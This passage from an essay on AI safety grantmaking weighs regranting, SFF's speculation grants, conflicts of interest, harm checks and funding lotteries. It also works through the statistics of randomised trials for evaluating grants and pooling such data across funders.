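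The calculation also can't show that regranting works better than other methods. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, and by the same arithmetic that stake would now be worth about $24 million, three times Manifund's.

Manifund chose this example in hindsight, after asking an AI model to rank all its regrants. That matters less for the claim about repayment, because one large enough success can pay for many failures, but it makes the example weak evidence about how future grants will do. A funder with no skill who makes 100 grants, each with a 1 percent chance of a fifty-fold return, has a 63 percent chance of at least one such success.

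#### Would someone else have paid?

When Timaeus's founders asked for money in 2023, they had no other funding, but their Manifund proposal mentioned broader requests already sent to SFF and another funder. Richardson (2025), in an earlier review for Manifund titled *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. On that view, the regrants let it start several months earlier and with more financial security. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, is "pretty sure" that the public support helped significantly to win the later grants. He was in a good position to know, though gratitude might lead him to overestimate its effect.

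A better calculation than the one with shares would multiply the value at stake by the chance that Timaeus would have failed without the regrants. If the value were the whole $32 million, a chance of 16 percent would be enough to repay the $5.2 million, which isn't absurd. But Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent that money on something else. If the work does 25 percent more good per dollar than the next-best use, the gain is only $8 million, and the chance would have to be 65 percent. A chance that high is hard to reconcile with Richardson's view that the other money would probably have come anyway.

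Starting earlier has some value in itself. Under the short AI timelines used above for grant lengths, finishing three months sooner makes research about a fifth more likely to pay off before automation, compared with about 1 percent under the long timelines. Manifund can send money within a week of a recommendation, which is still hard to beat for small grants, but its speed advantage over large funders has shrunk. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation for Resolution's $160 million.

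Altogether, the regrants to Timaeus look like a good early bet, but they don't show that the programme has paid for itself.

Some smaller grants make a more convincing case for discretion because the regrantor filled an obvious gap. In 2023, Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Other results are mixed. Two regrantors quickly supported an updated guide to AI safety research in 2024, which came out without the planned polished version for policymakers. One of them, Nanda, is less sure than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant. Such admissions are useful, and an outsider could use Manifund's public list of regrants to assess a random sample instead of only the successes.

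### Speculation grants

Many donors wait for someone else to fund a project to save their own money, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". SFF's speculation grants give donors less reason to wait. If a Speculator gives an organisation a quick grant of $50,000 and the next main round awards it $200,000, SFF deducts the $50,000 and pays $150,000. The quick grant changes only the timing when the main round would have funded the project anyway. If the main round awards nothing, the organisation keeps the $50,000.

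Each Speculator's budget then changes by a formula:

new budget = old budget − grant + (panel's value for the grant × multiplier)

The panel values each grant relative to the best use of money in the round. In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000. The panel thinks this did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best thing in the round. With a multiplier of 3, she gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. If Alice sits on the panel, SFF excludes her opinion from the calculation.

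The multiplier depends on how much the donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants to spend on these budgets in total, so he can expand or shrink the scheme without judging individual Speculators. The combined budgets have grown from about $4 million to about $20 million.

This is a neat way to reward good choices, but it judges them by a panel's opinion a few months later, well before most research has produced results. If Alice gives Ruta $50,000 and the panel sees no value in the loop check, Alice's budget falls to $150,000. SFF says she may fund work the panel is unlikely to value, and with a multiplier of 3, one popular grant can pay for one or two unpopular ones. But Speculators who keep backing unpopular ideas will run out of money, and those who predict the panel well will control more and more of it. SFF could correct for this by revisiting some grants after two or three years and restoring the budgets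 of Speculators the panel underrated.

The scheme combines individual discretion with an open application form. Ruta could apply without knowing a Speculator, but she would still need one to take an interest.

### Favouritism

Regrantors are likely to fund friends, colleagues and former students, and Manifund partly encourages this. For example, it would rather Evan Hubinger fund people he has mentored at MATS than MATS itself, because those people are less visible to other funders. Hubinger was one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, and he had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Ryan Kidd, another of the four, co-directs MATS, so his support wasn't a fully independent second opinion.

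The defence of regranting is that a mentor knows things that no application contains. Suppose a regrantor knows ten people well enough to judge them with a validity of 0.5, and funds the best one. An open call judges 200 strangers with a validity of 0.2 and also funds the best one. If the two groups are equally good on average, the regrantor's choice will be about 0.77 standard deviations above that average, compared with about 0.55 for the open call's.

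This works only if familiarity improves judgement. A regrantor whose judgement had a validity below about 0.36 would do worse than the open call. The MATS data give some reason for doubt, since references from AI safety organisations added nothing measurable to reviewers' scores. However, a mentor with months of close contact should know more than a short reference can convey. Even if regranting works well on average, a regrantor who funds only acquaintances does not help Ruta.

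The rules for a regrantor's conflicts of interest should depend on whether the regrantor stands to gain personally. At ARPA-E, a director with a conflict hands the proposal to another director, who also manages the project if it wins. This would suit grants to a regrantor's relatives, employer or own projects. Applying it to everyone a regrantor has mentored would lose much of the knowledge that regranting is meant to use. For those grants, disclosure and a second donor with no connection to the person may be enough. Kidd did something similar on Manifund. He listed his roles at several AI safety organisations and funded only part of a project to assess such organisations, partly because of his conflict of interest.

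### Courting, secrecy and publicity

People who want funding have good reason to befriend anyone who can award it without others' approval. The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, and commenters on its update debated whether it should. One favoured secrecy because applicants could otherwise study a regrantor's writing and design a project to appeal to them. The same commenter worried that regrantors would begin to suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, and knew someone who had quit grantmaking partly because of the flattery.

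However, secrecy about who has a budget seriously disadvantages outsiders. People in the right social circles will find out anyway, or at least meet some regrantors by accident, but someone outside those circles, such as a land surveyor, won't. Secrecy also makes favours harder to notice.

Manifund names its regrantors publicly. This attracts people seeking money, and its moderators have had to ask them not to post requests for donations on regrantors' profiles. But it also lets people who don't know regrantors socially ask them for funding. Published reasons for grants also let others notice if a regrantor keeps funding the same friends. Manifund refers grants that need privacy to other funders.

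Publicity can make funders less independent of each other, though. Manifund believes that early public comments from Hubinger and Kidd helped Timaeus win money from SFF. If SFF's evaluators relied on those comments, the two funders' support is weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be. A regrantor could publish the grant immediately and hold back the detailed praise until other funders have decided.

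A commenter on the Future Fund's update suggested a compromise: regrantors could anonymously post descriptions of what they want to fund, with an application form. Strangers could then apply without knowing whom to flatter. The funder would need to know the regrantors' names and publish them later so that people could check for favouritism.

### When one person funds what others refused

If 13 regrantors each have a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will fund it. With 100 regrantors, the chance rises to 99 percent. A committee would probably reject the project, but an applicant can keep asking regrantors until one agrees, even after most have said no.

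The same arithmetic is the best argument for regranting, because it also helps good ideas that a committee would almost certainly reject. Most bad grants in this field only waste money, such as $20,000 on a hopeless experiment, and a regrantor's small budget limits how often that can happen.

Harm needs stricter treatment because a regrantor's budget doesn't limit how much harm a grant can do. A $20,000 project could publish a technique that makes dangerous systems easier to build. It is therefore best to let any one regrantor approve a grant on its merits and let central staff block it for possible harm. If the staff check catches 80 percent of harmful projects, the chance that a harmful project is funded in a programme with 13 regrantors falls from 49 to about 10 percent. With 100 regrantors it is still about 20 percent, so a larger programme needs a better check.

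Regrantors can also learn from each other's refusals. SFF expects Speculators to tell the others about their decisions. A regrantor who hears that several colleagues have turned a project down should ask why before funding it. The regrantor can reasonably go ahead if they merely found it odd or unlikely to work, but one of them may know that the applicant misused an earlier grant, or have seen how the result could help someone do harm. Sharing every opinion would make regrantors more alike, so a funder might ask them to record their own view first and share only their reasons for thinking a project harmful or dishonest.

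## Combining and testing the methods in alignment funding

Most of the evidence on selection comes from large science agencies, which draw reviewers from whole disciplines and can count papers and citations afterwards. Alignment funders work under different conditions, so some of these findings apply better than others.

### How alignment funding differs

Coefficient Giving's choices shape much of the field. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how it has acknowledged its concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrive. The finding that reviewers disagree also applies to alignment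 funding, and bad luck with a reviewer does more harm when there are few other funders to try. The finding that scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant later did better work is less likely to hold, because a refused alignment researcher may leave the field.

Grantmakers are scarce too. Coefficient Giving expects each new one to move more than $30 million in the first year, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to spend. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post doubted the shortage, arguing that roughly 1,400 people in the field divided among 50 grantmakers is a manageable 28 each. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the better comparison is with the people who could be working in the field if someone funded them, a number nobody knows. Either way, the case for short first forms and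 draws before review applies well to alignment funding. Panels of twelve, or regular expert feedback like HHMI's, would be harder to copy.

Grantmakers and candidates also know one another. The 80,000 Hours guide discloses that Coefficient Giving is the organisation's main funder and the author's former employer. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival companies combined. Hazell says that grantmakers come from all kinds of backgrounds, and Coefficient Giving has hired some straight from university. But people with different careers can read the same forums and agree about which research matters. The Swedish evidence that committee members' colleagues got higher scores therefore applies strongly here. Anonymous review will probably work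 less well than it did in Austria, and three favourable opinions may provide little more evidence than one.

There is no agreed measure of success. Baig and colleagues found 83 percent agreement when a second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, but this covered only 50 of the 92 pairs, which they had already chosen for being clear. Hazell quotes Berger, who notes that more than 80 percent of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety. That figure is easy to calculate, but it measures whether people stay in the field and gives little information about their research. Findings about disagreement between reviewers apply to alignment funding because they don't depend on any measure of success. The comparison of papers that a machine learning conference had rejected and the study of HHMI investigators are weaker guides because both rely on citations, and a paper can be cited often without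 making any AI system safer.

Some grants might do harm. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, commenting on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some managers seemed "pretty negative" to others, particularly the more experienced managers. ARPA-E's directors mostly disregarded low scores, with no clear downside. An alignment funder can't safely do the same, because a single low score may come from the only reviewer who noticed a danger. It should ask reviewers about harm separately from merit, so that warnings aren't lost in an average score and reviewers can't block an idea merely because they find it odd.

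Finally, the amount of money available may soon change. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares. Pollard notes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges have risen quickly in value since March, when Transformer put them at $37.8 billion, and they could fall just as quickly. Nobody can force the donors to follow through, either. Still, 1 percent of $112 billion would roughly equal the $1 billion or so in AI grants that Coefficient Giving expected to direct in 2026.

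If money grows faster than the number of good applicants, results from very selective competitions will matter less. Raising the acceptance rate from 5 to 20 percent cuts the selection intensity from 2.06 to 1.40, so funders gain less from better reviewing and more from finding good people. New donors could help find them, as many know the research well. But the opinions of thousands of donors who share an employer won't all be independent, and some donors may hesitate to fund that employer's critics. Some recipients will refuse the money. METR, which evaluates AI models, takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, whereas the research group Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.

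### Judging projects and people separately

A normal application requires one person to have both a good idea and the ability to carry it out. *And how do we fix it?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes separating the two. Specialists would work out what the field needs and write detailed plans, and other people would then apply to run them. The funder would only have to decide whether an applicant could carry out the plan.

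The post offers two examples. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, runs a call named the Launch Sequence for projects that prepare the world for advanced AI. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for ideas, then helps find a funder and a leader. IFP prefers proposals from people who plan to lead the project themselves, so the call only partly separates ideas from people. The other, Atlas Computing, wants to employ full-time "field strategists" to find and define problems that no existing organisation covers. The post gives no results for either.

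Judging ideas and people separately could let a funder support many more good projects. Suppose that 20 percent of 900 applicants have an idea worth funding, 20 percent could carry one out well, and the two are unrelated. Only 36 applicants meet both conditions, but the funder could match the 180 good ideas with the 180 capable people and support up to 180 projects. The gain would be smaller if the same people tend to meet both conditions, or if capable people don't want to work on someone else's idea.

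There is some evidence that research taste and technical skill are different. MATS tested research taste by asking applicants to judge a hypothetical research direction, and their results correlated at only 0.03 with a combined score for background and technical skills. But MATS had already used the combined score to decide who took the test, which weakens the correlation, and it flagged 24 of the 393 test takers for cheating.

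Separate judging works better for new organisations than for research. A plan for an organisation can be fairly complete before anyone starts, but a research plan often changes after the first experiment, and the person who had the idea may know best what to try next. Hiring someone to follow a fixed plan also gives up the freedom that may have helped HHMI investigators.

Ruta could gain or lose from the change. She could submit her loop check to a call for ideas and be paid for it without a referee, but someone else might then do the research. If she applied to run another person's plan, the funder would judge her on her record and references rather than her idea, which is her best asset. A commenter on the post objected that referees have little reason to be honest, and that people who worked with a software engineer don't know whether they would make a good founder. A paid trial on the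 first week of the plan would be fairer to her. The commenter would rather make many small grants and reward good work afterwards, but paying afterwards excludes people who can't afford to work unpaid.

The post also recommends that large funders hire strategists and write down what AI safety needs to succeed. A published list of wanted projects would help outsiders learn what funders are looking for. But if a few people with similar views write it, consensus filtering happens before anyone applies, and there will be no rejected applications to show what the field missed.

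### An illustration with $10 million a year

The design below is an illustration, not a tested programme. Its open call and budget are about the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's in the year to March 2023. The other numbers are assumptions:

- **Open call:** 900 people complete a short form. Two readers spend 15 minutes each on it, and either one can send it to full review. For the 300 that go on, two reviewers score the plan without seeing the applicant's name and a third scores a sample of the applicant's work, at 40 minutes each.
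- **Lottery:** The funder supports the 50 highest-ranked applicants outright. The next 120 enter an equal draw for 60 awards.
- **Nominators:** Forty people, mostly from neighbouring fields, suggest three candidates each and spend an hour on each letter. Two assessors then spend an hour each on every candidate.
- **Regrantors:** Twelve people have $150,000 each and work five hours a month. Their grants average $30,000, and all other awards are $50,000.
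- **Checks:** Staff spend two hours checking for possible harm and conflicts of interest on each likely winner, including everyone in the draw.

| Channel | Money | Awards | Selectors' hours | Where a refused candidate can go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call, outright awards | $2.5m | 50 | 1,150 | The draw, if ranked 51 to 170; otherwise the regrantors |
| Open call, lottery | $3.0m | 60 | 240 | The regrantors, or next year's call |
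| Nominators | $1.5m | 30 | 420 | The open call or the regrantors |
| Regrantors | $1.8m | 60 | 840 | Another regrantor, or the open call |
| Running costs and evaluation | $1.2m | | | |
| Total | $10.0m | 200 | 2,650 | |

The first row includes the time spent reading all 900 applications. At $100 an hour, the selectors' time would cost $265,000, paid from the running costs.

If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the top 50 candidates and drawing 60 by lottery from the next 120 keeps about 94 percent of the benefit of taking the top 110. The lottery also gives the funder a fair comparison between lottery winners and losers every year.

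Regrantors can read refused applications if the applicant agrees, but they don't see the scores because these might put them off. An applicant with a 5 percent chance in the open call, 2 percent through the nominators and 5 percent with the regrantors has about a 12 percent chance overall if the decisions are independent. If everyone has the same opinion of the applicant's idea, the extra channels barely raise the chance of funding. A refusal for harm or dishonesty should apply to every channel.

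A simpler programme could give the whole budget to regrantors. Bergal considered this for the Long-Term Future Fund and guessed that it would miss a number of good grants that came through the application form. But keeping both channels takes a lot of work. The 2,650 hours equal about 1.7 full-time jobs, so each full-time worker would grant about $5 million, compared with the $30 million or more that Coefficient Giving expects. The funder could pay outsiders for most of this work, since only the 520 hours of checks need its own staff. Even so, a funder that can't find enough good readers should drop a channel rather than rush them all.

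### What a funder could learn from the draw

The 60 winners and 60 losers of each draw differ only by chance, so a later difference in their work is evidence of what the grant did. The number of people needed in each group depends on d, the true difference in standard deviations:

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With 60 in each group, d must be about 0.51. Few grants are likely to have an effect that large.

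Rare successes need more people. If a proportion p₁ of losers and p₂ of winners produce an exceptional result, the formula becomes:

people in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, this gives about 430 people in each group. A more exact version gives 435, so a funder should plan for about 440 to allow for a few people it can't trace. With only 60 in each group, the funder would expect three exceptional losers and six exceptional winners. Even if the grant doubled the rate, there would be at least as many exceptional losers as exceptional winners about one time in five.

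| People in each group | Years of draws for one funder | Smallest difference in average quality it can reliably detect | Smallest rise from a 5% success rate it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.51 standard deviations | to about 22% |
| 120 | 2 | 0.36 | to about 16% |
| 300 | 5 | 0.23 | to about 11% |
| 440 | 7 to 8 | 0.19 | to about 10% |

Some applicants who lose the draw will win a regrant instead, which makes the groups more alike. If a fifth of them do, and it helps them as much as the original award would have, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth and the study needs 56 percent more people to detect it as reliably. It is still better to let losers apply for regrants, analyze everyone in the group the draw put them in, and accept the weaker test, because barring losers would deny people money for the sake of cleaner data.

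#### Judging the work without knowing who won

After 18 months, the funder could ask each winner and loser for their best piece of work, remove names and acknowledgements, and send it to outside judges. The judges should also guess whether each piece came from a winner. If they are right much more than half the time, they have probably recognised some of the work, as is likely in a small field.

The funder has to count people who produced nothing. Suppose most of the winners (50) but only half of the losers (30) send in work. Those losers would be the most determined ones, so comparing only the submitted work could make a useful grant look worthless.

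Disagreement between judges makes the test weaker than the table suggests. If judges' scores correlate at 0.2 and the funder averages four of them, a true difference of half a standard deviation shows up as only 0.35. The study then needs about 126 people in each group instead of 63, or about 94 with eight judges. Four judges spending two hours on each of 120 people would take 960 hours, or $96,000 at the same hourly rate.

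Outside money is available for testing these methods. The Science for Progress Initiative at J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, offers up to $500,000 for a full trial of how science works and up to $75,000 for a pilot, according to J-PAL's *Request for proposals*.

#### Recording who found whom

The draw measures the effect of a grant, but it can't show which channel finds people the others miss. To learn that, the funder should record every channel through which each candidate arrived, with dates, and ask all applicants how they heard of the call. It should keep these records for unsuccessful candidates too.

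The overlap between two channels can give a rough estimate of how many strong candidates both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose assessors judge 100 open-call applicants and 40 nominees to be strong, and 20 people are in both groups. The open call has then found half of the strong nominees. If it also found half of all strong candidates, there are about 200, of whom the two channels together found 120 and missed 80. This assumes that strong nominees are no more likely to apply than other strong candidates. If nominators mostly name people who would have applied anyway, the true number missed is higher.

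The funder could also pick its nominators and regrantors at random from the same list, as the Future Fund partly did, to see whether having a budget changes which researchers they find.

### Pooling results across funders

A single funder would need more than seven years to detect a doubling of rare successes, which is too long for anyone with short AI timelines. Four funders of this size could do it in two years, with 480 winners and 480 losers. MATS could also contribute. It put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026. If it had drawn lots for the last 60 places among those people and the 60 weakest candidates who received offers, one cohort would have produced 60 winners and about 63 losers to compare. But MATS mentors choose their own fellows, so the draws would have to take place within each research group, and mentors would have to accept some people they had ranked lower.

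Funders that combine results from their lotteries should compare each winner with losers of the same draw, then average the results across draws. If they instead put all winners in one group and all losers in another, grants could look more useful than they are, because one funder may attract stronger applicants and also make more awards. They also need a common identifier for each person, because someone who loses one funder's draw may win another's.

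A neutral party would need to keep the pooled data. *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* suggests that a third party could compile a collective "anti-portfolio", a record of good work that funders turned down, and expects this to be unpopular but very valuable. But any funder that rejects hundreds of people will reject a few who do well, so a list of only those successes would make every funder look foolish. The third party would also have to track the rejected people who failed.

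If funders see one another's scores before deciding, one bad review could hurt a candidate's chances with all of them. Funders should therefore send their records to the keeper only after making their decisions, except for warnings about harm or dishonesty, which they can send earlier.

#### Following people whom funders refused

Drawing lots doesn't in itself wrong the losers, because some applicants would go unfunded under any rule. Tracking them afterwards for a study requires more care. The funder should ask for consent on the application form, before anyone knows the result, and hide the answer from reviewers so that nobody feels pressure to agree. It should pay people for answering surveys and let them leave the study at any time.

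Privacy is difficult in such a small field. A dataset that lists a land surveyor working on reasoning checks would identify Ruta even without her name, and let future employers see that a funder had refused her. Whoever keeps the dataset should therefore publish only totals for fairly large groups. Winners may need privacy too. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11 percent of the money the Long-Term Future Fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly.

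People who have left the field are the least likely to answer a survey, and more of them will be losers than winners. If 55 winners reply but only 35 losers do, the losers who reply will probably be those doing well. The keeper can reduce this bias by looking up the public work of everyone who consented, whether or not they answer.
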